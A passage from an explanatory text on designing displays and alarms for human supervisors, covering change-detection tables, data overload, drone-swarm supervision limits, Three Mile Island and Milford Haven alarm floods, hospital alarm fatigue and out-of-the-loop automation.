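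St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, review experiments in which people watched a simulated airspace for threatening aircraft. Significant changes included an aircraft leaving its air lane, speeding up or turning on its fire-control radar. With only a map of the current situation, people missed as many as 48 percent of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, and 30 percent even when they were watching the whole time. They also overestimated their ability to detect changes and underestimated how much automatic detection would help.

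St. John and Smallman recommend that software detect the changes, notify the user unobtrusively, give an overview that helps the user set priorities, and provide details on demand. Their tool, CHEX ("Change History EXplicit"), lists changes in a table at the edge of the workspace. Each row gives the aircraft's number, the time and a short description, and users can sort the rows by whatever matters for the task. Selecting a row circles the aircraft on the map and highlights its other changes in the table.

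Two solutions that seem more obvious did worse than CHEX. One drew a red circle on the map around every aircraft that had changed. Users had no clear place to start, and took 29 percent longer to find critical changes than with CHEX. The other replayed what the user had missed at high speed, and was worse than having no tool at all. Users still had to spot the changes themselves, and they weren't watching the live situation during the replay.

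CHEX can list only the kinds of change that its rules cover, and a user who relies on the table may look less carefully for other changes. A GDTA can help designers write the rules by letting them ask, for each decision, which changes would affect it. In an MCC, a specialist returning from a phone call would want to know that a standby radio had failed, but probably not that a room had warmed by half a degree.

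The best layout also depends on the task. When people supervised a mission using a map with messages attached, they did better if new messages appeared immediately and older ones stayed hidden until needed. St. John and Smallman suggest that some clutter may be worthwhile just after an interruption, when the user's main task is catching up, but not during ordinary monitoring. They invented CHEX and took part in the experiments that support it, so independent tests would be useful.

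### Are the principles too broad?

A designer could use Endsley's principles to defend either the red circles or the CHEX table, since both draw attention to changes that might require a new goal, but couldn't tell from the principles which is faster. The principles can also conflict, because an overview takes space from information about the current goal and a prediction adds clutter. Two competent teams could follow all six principles and produce very different screens.

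Endsley and Jones concede that their principles are too broad to fully determine a design, and that some features will work less well than designers expect. They rely on testing to choose between the possibilities. This is reasonable for a designer, who can use the principles to reject poor ideas early and test the rest. It is a weaker defense of the principles themselves, because designers can credit them when a design succeeds and say they were badly applied when it fails. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same requirements, give only some of them the principles, and compare the resulting displays.

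Designers can make the principles more concrete by setting a standard before they draw anything. Endsley recommends requirements that are specific, measurable and focused on performance. For an MCC, "support global SA" could become "after a two-minute interruption, a specialist can take no more than ten seconds to name every service that has no backup". Designers can then compare two layouts that both follow the principles by testing them on the same task.

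## Reducing data overload without hiding what matters

Predictions, overviews and uncertainty ranges take up screen space, so designers who add them soon feel pressure to remove something else. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a US Air Force report republished as a journal article in 2002, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) explain why removing data so often helps less than expected. They drew on their earlier studies of cockpits, operating rooms, nuclear plants and Space Shuttle mission control. They argue that designers usually treat overload as a problem of quantity, when the harder problem is recognizing which data matter at the moment.

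### Three diagnoses and three cures

A screen looks cluttered when its marks don't form meaningful objects, so adding marks that group related readings can make it less cluttered. The simplest diagnosis of data overload is that the screen shows too much and should show less. Some older design guidelines even set the optimal share of lit pixels at 18 percent. Woods and colleagues object that people don't see in pixels. They quote the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who looked out of a window and saw a house, trees and sky, not 327 shades of brightness and color.

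Data overload can also be seen as a workload bottleneck, in which people have more reports or messages than they can examine in the time available. Woods and colleagues accept that this describes the experience of intelligence analysts, whom their report was meant to help. One response is to use software to search, sort and notify, but the software also creates work, because someone has to direct it and understand what it is doing.

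They prefer the diagnosis that people can't know in advance which data will turn out to be significant, and their remedy is to organize the data so that significant patterns stand out. Their example is a printout from an Ohio radio telescope in 1977. Every 12 seconds, the computer printed a new row of characters giving the signal strength in each of 50 radio channels, with one column per channel. Most people would see a meaningless mass of numbers and letters, but the astronomer Jerry Ehman noticed the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The signal had risen and fallen as it would if a source fixed among the stars had passed through the telescope's beam. Ehman could spot this because the layout was consistent, the background was usually quiet, and he knew what such a source would look like.

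### Why no fixed filter is always right

The significance of a piece of data depends on other data, on what has already happened, and on what the observer is trying to do. Woods and colleagues call this context sensitivity. For example, the same message that valve X is closed can have different implications. If the valve should be closed, the message is routine. If it should be open, somebody needs to correct it. The problem is more urgent if the valve blocks the only path now filling a reservoir, unless another path is available or nobody needs the reservoir at the moment.

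What an alarm means also depends on what the operator is thinking at the time. During normal running it suggests that something has gone wrong, but during a repair it may suggest that the operator has misdiagnosed the fault, because the plant isn't responding as expected.

When computer alarms appeared during Apollo 11's descent to the moon, mission controllers had to decide whether they mattered. An alarm with a given number could be trivial or a reason to abandon the landing, so the controllers had written rules that took context into account. Some alarms called for an abort even if they happened only once. The controllers could ignore others if they happened once, or if they kept happening while other indicators were normal.

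A filter that gives each item a fixed importance can't make these distinctions, so it will sometimes hide something that matters. A filter that hides a useful reading once a year may still be worth having if the user can tell that something is missing and get it back quickly. Hiding information is most dangerous when the user has no reason to look for it.

### How the usual cures fail

Showing less data on one screen usually means moving the rest to another. The user then sees a large system through what Woods and colleagues call a keyhole, and has to know which screen to open. They mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the critical piece of data is usually unimportant. A designer who ranked data by average usefulness would probably have moved it to a secondary screen.

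Filtering by priority has the same weakness. In 1997 Laurent Kabila unexpectedly emerged as the leader of the rebels in Zaire's civil war. Reports of his ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda would have seemed minor before then, but afterwards they helped explain his rise. Woods and colleagues argue that letting users call up low-priority data, as developers often suggest, doesn't solve the problem. Users would first have to suspect that the data were relevant, which is what they need help with.

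A summary can leave out information a person needs to judge it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave detailed information about the missiles and the missions' requirements. The other showed this information graphically at a higher level and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. In preliminary tests, military users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt that the graphical one didn't show enough to understand the problem fully.

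Software that selects data automatically must use context to determine which data matter. Until the mid-1980s, people chose the significant findings for diagnostic programs. When developers then connected the programs directly to the sensors of working systems, the programs investigated every change in the data and immediately bogged down. The developers had to add a layer that used a model of what was affecting the system to pick out unexpected changes.

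Part of this objection is outdated. Woods and colleagues criticized search tools that counted words and so couldn't tell the European Space Agency from other organizations called ESA. Language models now handle such ambiguity well and can use much more context. But a user still may not know why software chose certain items or what it left out. Woods and colleagues noted that people often preferred to sort documents by date or source, because they understood the order and could judge what they might be missing.

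### Organizing data instead of removing it

Woods and colleagues recommend highlighting some data while keeping the rest accessible, because people need to notice when to shift their attention. They suggest several ways to do this, which designers can combine.

The designer can organize data around a model of the domain, so that a valve's position appears with the flow it controls and the reservoir it fills. Software can also turn streams of readings into events, such as "reservoir began to empty at 14:05", and show how events differ from what the user should expect. Expected changes may need no attention unless they fail to happen, which may be the first sign of trouble. For example, if an operator opens a valve and the flow stays the same, a display that highlights only changes will not show the problem.

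A display can show both individual items and the pattern they form together, so that people can shift focus without losing track of the whole. Woods and colleagues describe a display for planning medical evacuations by air, in which each patient has a graphic mark and the marks together show bottlenecks in the schedule. A planner can see a bottleneck and then trace the patients in it. Older control rooms helped in a cruder way by keeping each instrument in one place, so operators could notice a change in their peripheral vision. Operators often lost this ability when computer screens replaced the wall of instruments.

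They judge a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. A page can fail this test even if it gives the correct answer to every question, because people may not think to ask the question that matters.

### A plant screen with 200 readings

In an invented plant, pumps send cooling water from a tank through heat exchangers and back. The old interface has eight pages of 25 readings, and each reading has fixed limits. A designer groups 188 of the 200 readings under five functions. For each function, the new screen shows one main value and the range that software expects at the plant's current output.

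| Function | Readings in the group | Main value | Expected now | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulate water | 38 | Flow leaving the tank, in cubic meters an hour | 115 to 125 | 120 |
| Keep water in the loop | 46 | Flow leaving minus flow returning, in cubic meters an hour | 0 to 3 | 8 |
| Remove heat | 52 | Heat removed as a percentage of heat produced | 97 to 103 | 99 |
| Hold pressure | 24 | Pressure after the pumps, in bar | 5.5 to 6.5 | 6.0 |
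| Power the pumps | 28 | Spare electrical capacity, in percent | Above 20 | 35 |

The new screen shows a leak. 120 cubic meters leave the tank each hour and only 112 return. On the old pages, both flows were within their fixed limits of 50 to 150, which had to be wide enough for every level of output. The tank's level also looked normal, because an automatic valve was adding 8 cubic meters of fresh water an hour. With the old pages, an operator could have found the leak only by comparing readings from different pages.

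The same screen could hide a failing pump. Three pumps normally deliver 40 cubic meters an hour each and can deliver up to 50. If one weakens and can deliver only 25, the controller speeds up the other two to 47.5 each. The total is still 120, so "Circulate water" looks healthy. But spare capacity has fallen from 30 to 5, and if the weak pump stops, the other two can deliver only 100. On the old page, an experienced operator might have noticed 25 beside two readings of 47.5. The designer could restore that clue by adding a small bar for each pump's flow next to the total, and could also show spare capacity.

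A bad sensor could hide the leak. If the meter on the returning water reads 120 instead of 112, the calculated loss is zero. The fresh water flow provides a check, because a tank that needs 8 cubic meters an hour to stay level must be losing 8. If the screen shows both the calculated loss and the fresh water flow, the operator can see that they disagree.

The 12 remaining readings, one of which might come from a smoke detector in a cable room, fit none of the functions. They still need a fixed place on the screen, because leaving out readings that don't fit the model is another form of filtering.

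Woods and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals carry such risks, since the model may be wrong for the situation and it may be hard for software to determine what to expect. They also note that experts tend to return to the raw data when uncertainty is high and the consequences are serious. The operator should therefore be able to open any function and see all its readings. To look for hidden faults, a designer can list the likely ones, work out which readings each would change, and check whether anything on the main screen would move.

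### How this compares with Endsley's advice

Endsley also thinks that people rarely simply lack data. In her breakdown of SA errors, the largest single cause, at 30 percent, was failing to monitor or observe data that was present. For the cooling plant, her advice to present Level 2 information directly would probably lead to the same figure for lost water.

Endsley's approach differs in that it decides what belongs on a screen by deriving each role's requirements from its goals. She expects this to prevent overload because an analyst can specify what each role needs. Woods and colleagues would see a risk in treating that list as complete. If no expert mentions the smoke detector in the interviews, it won't appear in the GDTA, and a designer who works only from the chart will leave it out. Endsley's principle of keeping an overview of all goals reduces this risk only for goals the analysis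 has found.

A team can combine the approaches, as Kaber and colleagues did for the Rostock laboratory. A designer could use the GDTA to choose what to emphasize, but not what to delete.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Even with a well-organized display, a supervisor's time is limited. If each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person can supervise at most 15 vehicles. The practical limit is lower, because several vehicles may need help at once and switching between them takes time.

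Cummings and colleagues report an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2004) in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether new targets appeared slowly or quickly. They add that air traffic control studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. But they describe these results as narrow in scope, and 16 is not a general limit on human ability.

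More recent work with drones has found a gradual decline in output per drone as fleets grow. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones using a mixed-reality model of the site. The amount of inspection per drone fell slightly between 5 and 10 drones and more between 10 and 15. Because the first drop was small, 10 drones still inspected far more in total than 5. Going from 10 to 15 also increases the total if each drone's output falls by less than a third. The pilots' awareness of the mission, measured with SAGAT, showed no single trend as the number of drones increased. Their own ratings showed a clearer pattern, with perceived awareness and workload moving in opposite directions.

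*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) found no such decline among pilots supervising drones for the delivery company Wing. The researchers varied the number of active drones and the number of sites they flew from, and the pilots had good to very good awareness throughout. The researchers' conclusion that they had debunked the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance is too broad, because they assessed awareness subjectively and people can feel well informed while missing something. The result is still useful evidence that adding highly automated drones need not overload a pilot.

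The largest swarms supervised by one person were in US military field trials, described in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). One commander completed missions with a swarm of 100, although the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. According to Oregon State University, commanders chose a "play" for a group to carry out and made small adjustments, as a quarterback does, rather than driving individual vehicles. A commander can finish a mission this way without knowing what every robot is doing, so the trials provide little evidence about whether a commander would notice one robot behaving dangerously.

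These findings are easier to reconcile if we count the separate decisions a person has to make rather than the vehicles. One hundred robots carrying out four plays may demand less attention than 16 missiles that each need a new target. A supervisor of a group still has to know where the group is and where it is heading. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people guided 20 simulated robots with a tablet display based on a GDTA. The robots searched for a target by themselves, while the people marked hazardous areas and could push nearby robots away with a swipe. Perception and projection were key to how well people did. The number of robots never varied, so the experiment can't show how many robots a person could guide before performance began to fall.

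Sudden changes in the number of drones may also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), adding four drones left workload the same as or lower than the baseline, while removing four tended to raise it. With changes of eight, workload no longer differed between increases and decreases, but accuracy dropped after an increase and improved slightly after a decrease. A team that tests an interface only with a constant fleet of 15 could therefore miss a problem that appears when a supervisor with seven drones takes over eight more from a colleague.

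## Designing alarms and alerts that people notice and believe

Someone supervising 15 drones or a plant with 200 readings can't check everything continuously, so designers add alarms to call attention to what the person isn't watching. An alarm helps only if the person notices it and believes it enough to act. These aims can conflict, because people may start ignoring warnings if every warning is made hard to miss.

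### How prominence ends up in the wrong place

Salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings through color, brightness, movement or sound. A user immediately notices one red symbol among 60 gray ones, but if 20 symbols are red, the user has to read them one by one.

Too much red is a common form of misplaced salience, one of Endsley's SA demons. In many American power plants, a red light traditionally means a valve is open or a pump is running, so a plant operating normally is covered in red lights. Flashing draws the eye even at the edge of vision, and designers waste this effect when they use flashing for routine states such as a battery charging.

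Another cause is basing an alarm's prominence on the sensor instead of the consequence. Suppose an engineer sets a "very high" limit on every tank, and the software turns any tank above its limit red. A tank of wash water then looks as urgent as a tank of fuel. The problem grows when equipment comes from many suppliers. Lloyd's Register (2024) interviewed ships' watchkeepers, analyzed their alarm data, and concluded that many separate alarm requirements have unintended consequences when combined on one ship.

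An alert's prominence should depend on how bad the outcome would be and how soon the operator has to act. To check this, a reviewer can photograph the screen on an ordinary day, pick out the five most conspicuous items, and ask an operator what they would do about each. Any item that needs no action should be less prominent.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed.

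More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it "wasn't giving us any useful information." A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even before the accident. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reports that the alarm lights were poorly organized, not color-coded and not in order of priority. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

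The crew had evidence that the valve was open. Under an emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe meant the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually hot, and the crew dismissed the reading. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the reactor building, a clear sign of a leak, but the crew didn't recognize what it meant. They believed the system had too much water and had already cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which led to severe damage to the reactor core.

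Fewer alarms might have made the sump alarm stand out, but the crew would still have had to understand it, and their training and procedures had not prepared them for this kind of leak. The clearest display fault was the valve light, which should have shown the valve's measured position. The plant's architect-engineer had recognized during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but nobody resolved the problem.

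### Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several processing units. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously. Liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overfilled part of the system that carries waste gas to be burned. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped.

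In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds on average. They could not have read them all, let alone worked out which mattered. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings. It also notes that the control room's graphics gave no overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

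In both accidents, a valve indication was false, and a burst of alarms made the evidence against it harder to find. At Milford Haven, a simple comparison of the liquid entering and leaving the vessel could have exposed the fault and given operators a reason to doubt the valve display hours before the alarms peaked.

### How many alarms are too many?

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can handle them. The process industries' two main documents for defining floods numerically are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines figures from both. It says a flood starts when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate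 drops below five in ten minutes.

| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Below 1% | Up to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Below 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
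| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Below 1% | Up to 5% | Above 5% |

At the average alarm rate, an operator has about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process respond. About 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. At Milford Haven, even if the operators had split the alarms equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the flood threshold.

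These figures come from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the American National Standards Institute's store now labels ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as historical. A team should therefore check the latest text before writing a number into a contract. The benchmarks are for large plants with central control rooms, so other industries need to adjust them.

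An average alarm rate can hide floods. A console with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, which meets the target. But if all 144 arrive within one hour, the operator faces an average of 24 every ten minutes, and the console is in flood for about 4 percent of the day. A plant can also meet every target by deleting useful alarms. Slaugenhaupt makes the related point in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that effective alarms depend on the right choices, not on reaching a specific number.

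### Two and a half million hospital alarms

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

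Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They used all the recorded signals and checked a sample twice, agreeing on 95 percent of it. They judged 88.8 percent of the alarms false, with rates ranging from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97 percent for a type of slow heartbeat. One patient, whose heart produced weak signals in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45 percent of all the alarms they judged, so the overall figure depends heavily on that person. The study also examined only alarms, so it can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

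Some alarms were accurate but useless. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent, but nobody did. Staff can also trigger alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites Lawless's seven-day count in a children's intensive care unit, where 68 percent of 2,176 alarms were false, 26 percent came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and only 5 percent led to a change in treatment.

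Drug alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes a risky dose or combination, have a similar problem. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. An override can be the right decision, though. When Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient alerts in 2014, prescribers had overridden about half, and about half of the overrides the researchers reviewed were appropriate. A hospital therefore has to review individual cases, as well as count overrides, to learn whether its alerts work.

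### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

Most alarms for rare events will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector has 95 percent sensitivity, so it catches 95 percent of events, and 95 percent specificity, so it stays silent in 95 percent of checks without an event.

In 100,000 checks, there are 100 events and 99,900 checks without one. The detector catches 95 of the events and misses 5. It also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other checks, which is 4,995 times. Of the 5,090 alarms, only 95 are true, or 1.9 percent. In general, if *p* is the event's frequency, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the true share of alarms is

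*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

Raising the threshold, so that only more extreme readings trigger an alarm, reduces false alarms but increases missed events. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that readings with and without the event follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Specificity | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Events caught | Events missed | True share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
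| 95% | 4,995 | 95 | 5 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 999 | 83 | 17 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 58 | 42 | 37% |

At the highest threshold, the detector misses 42 events instead of 5, and most of its alarms are still false. The right threshold varies from alarm to alarm because it depends on how harmful a miss is compared with an unnecessary check.

Adding a second signal can work better. If the alarm sounds only when two independent detectors agree, each with the original 95 percent figures, it catches about 90 events, misses 10 and produces about 250 false alarms. About 27 percent of alarms are then true. But the detectors have to be independent. Drew and colleagues describe a case in which a movement such as brushing teeth probably looked like a dangerous heart rhythm on the monitor and disturbed the breathing signal at the same time. The blood pressure signal was unaffected, so it would have been a better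 second check.

Delaying an alarm can also help when the condition allows it. In one of the San Francisco units, the monitors raised 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The change must last at least a minute to count as a sign of this, but 91 percent of the alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have removed those alarms with little risk to patients. A delay is riskier for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors gave 168 true alarms for it, but only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. A ten-second delay would have removed 143 of the 168 alarms and kept those for all 12 long episodes, but staff would have reached those patients ten seconds later.

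### Endsley's principles and the work of alarm management

In Endsley and Jones's handbook, an alarm is one piece of evidence that a person combines with others. A pilot who hears a warning checks the instruments before acting, partly because earlier warnings have been false. Alarm management, the engineering practice behind EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, focuses on which alarms should exist and when they should sound. The table pairs four of the handbook's principles with the closest practice.

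| Principle | Closest practice in alarm management | What the display designer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize false alarms | Reviewing each alarm; adding delays and filters | Help the team weigh misses against false alarms |
| Give people a way to confirm an alarm | Little direct equivalent | Put the underlying signal and an independent one beside the alarm |
| Support diagnosis of several alarms | Grouping; suppressing expected alarms | Show what came first and how the faults connect |
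| Don't make alarms the only cue | Little direct equivalent | Show trends and predictions before a limit is reached |

The central practice is rationalization, in which a team reviews every existing or proposed alarm against written rules and records why it should exist. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's definition, an alarm must indicate a problem that needs the operator to act, which rules out many candidates, such as "Pump started normally". Reviewing thousands of alarms takes a lot of time, so a plant with a fairly healthy system can start with the "bad actors" that repeat often and unnecessarily. But if most alarms have high priority, changing them one at a time can make matters worse, and the team needs a full review.

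Many of the alarms that sound most often have simple causes. A level that hovers around its limit of 80 percent may trigger an alarm dozens of times an hour. With a deadband, the alarm starts at 80 percent but doesn't clear until the level falls to, say, 77. Teams can test such changes before making them by applying the new rules to the past month's alarms and counting how many remain. They should also check that the rules keep every alarm that led to a useful action.

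Suppression stops an alarm from reaching the operator while its condition is still present. Software can do this automatically, for example by silencing a low-flow alarm when someone has deliberately stopped the pump. An operator can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. The time limit matters because the operator may forget having shelved the alarm. A visible list of shelved alarms helps at a change of shift.

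Grouping combines alarms that have the same cause. If a pump stops and triggers alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature, the screen can show "Pump 2 stopped" with those three alarms underneath. But a display that only updates the alarm count from three to four could hide a second fault in the same group. The group should alert the operator again when an alarm arrives that the first fault doesn't explain.

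The missing equivalents in the table show where alarm management falls short in supporting awareness. In San Francisco, the monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two. The nurse scientists could judge 94 percent of the alarms from the seven views, and sometimes the only undisturbed view was not on the bedside screen. A nurse at the bedside would have had to print all seven to see it. Displaying the clearest view beside each alarm would make each one quicker to confirm, though it wouldn't reduce the number of alarms.

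Good evidence shows that hospitals can cut the number of alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the default alarm settings on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center, and audible alarms fell by 89 percent. The staff reported no harm from missed events. This is encouraging, but missed emergencies are rare, so a single unit can't easily show that a change is safe. If a unit has 50 emergencies after a change and misses none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Hospitals would need to pool results from many units to rule out a smaller increase in harm.

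### Fatigue or good judgment?

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. Some think constant alarms wear people out or dull their senses. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (2014) describes staff who become desensitized, less alert and less confident that an alarm is urgent. Others think people learn how often an alarm is right and respond accordingly. The cause matters because reducing the number of alerts helps if people are tired, but alerts need to be more reliable if people have learned to doubt them. The same applies to any stream of warnings or requests, including an AI agent's requests for approval.

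Laboratory experiments support the second account. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. Most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This isn't always wise, since a person should check even a doubtful alarm if a miss would be disastrous. But it suggests that people were judging the alarms and hadn't simply stopped hearing them. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments* (2019) reports that when Sowan and colleagues asked nurses what interfered most with their response to alarms, the nurses ranked frequent false alarms first.

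Field studies give less clear results. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders for primary care clinicians, who accepted fewer as the number per visit rose, especially when the reminders were repeats. But acceptance of a newly introduced reminder didn't decline over time, which is hard to explain if clinicians were becoming desensitized. Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found evidence of both fatigue and good judgment. Nurses responded more slowly with each hour of a shift, but faster to alarms for lethal rhythms and to patients whose earlier alarms had needed treatment.

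Unreliable alarms don't always make people less likely to respond. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts in US air traffic control, of which 47 percent were false. Controllers in centers with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. They didn't depend on the alerts because they could see the aircraft on radar and had often begun to act before the alert, whereas a nurse outside a patient's room can't see the patient.

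Judgment and fatigue probably both affect how nurses respond, and the number of alarms limits even a perfectly rational person. With the detector in the worked example, checking an alarm is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wasted check, as missing a cardiac arrest easily does. But at 187 alarms a day, two-minute checks would take more than six hours per bed. Nurses who skip some alarms may be making the best use of their time, but they will occasionally skip a real emergency. A designer can find out which remedy a unit needs by changing the accuracy and frequency of alarms separately. If nurses respond better when alarms become more accurate but no less frequent, distrust was a large part of the problem. Workload was a large part if they respond better to fewer alarms that are no more accurate.

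## Keeping operators aware when tasks are automated

Controllers at radar centers with many false conflict alerts still responded to the true ones, because they were already watching the aircraft. Automation tends to remove this safeguard, since people who no longer do a task have less reason to follow it. This can cause the out-of-the-loop problem, one of Endsley's SA demons. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which the people overseeing automation become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as the automation becomes more capable and reliable.

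### Three ways out of the loop

The most familiar cause is poor monitoring. People become less vigilant during long periods of watching, and they come to trust a system that keeps working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit, and only one person on board survived. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) attributes the accident to the crew's reliance on that warning. Researchers call such reliance complacency, but the term is sometimes unfair, because a busy person who seldom checks a reliable system may be using their time well.

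Another cause is a shift from active to passive processing. People watching software make a decision can look at the facts without gathering them or working out what they mean, which they would have to do to decide for themselves. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules. They compared five levels of control, in which participants decided alone, received advice, approved the system's choices, could veto them, or had no say.

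When the expert system failed, participants who had been less involved generally took longer to decide, and their awareness had been poorer. A later analysis scored both effects at −0.84, on a scale where −1 means that the outcome worsened with every increase in automation. The participants still perceived the basic data but understood less of what it meant, so the loss was mainly at Level 2. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely reason.

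Automation can also hide feedback that people would notice if they did the task by hand. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific on which one engine gradually failed. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust, so the pilot was unaware of the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side.

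A design team needs to know which cause it is dealing with. Better feedback might have helped the 747's pilot, but it does little for someone who has stopped looking at the display.

### Whether to automate, and which part of the work

Endsley and Jones advise designers to automate only if necessary. An FAA design standard is stricter, allowing automation of a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance in the task. Taken literally, this would forbid most automation, since software that takes over a task nearly always reduces someone's involvement in it. A more practical test is whether an operator could take over after an hour of not doing the task. If they couldn't, the system needs to be able to reach a safe state by itself, as a train does when it brakes automatically.

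If some automation is justified, the designer has to choose which part of the work to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four stages, which the table illustrates for a plant that is losing cooling water.

| Stage | What the software does | What is left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Brings the flow readings together on one screen | Finding the leak, choosing a response and carrying it out |
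| Analyzing information | Calculates that the plant is losing 8 cubic meters an hour | Choosing a response and carrying it out |
| Choosing an action | Recommends shutting off one heat exchanger | Accepting or rejecting the advice, and closing the valves |
| Carrying out the action | Closes the valves | Checking the result |

Endsley and Jones recommend using automation to carry out routine actions and help people understand the situation, while leaving decisions to people. Kaber and Endsley tested part of this advice with 30 students, who had to eliminate colored boxes on a screen before the boxes reached the center. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. Students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer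 helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies, perhaps because they then had to consider its strategies as well as their own.

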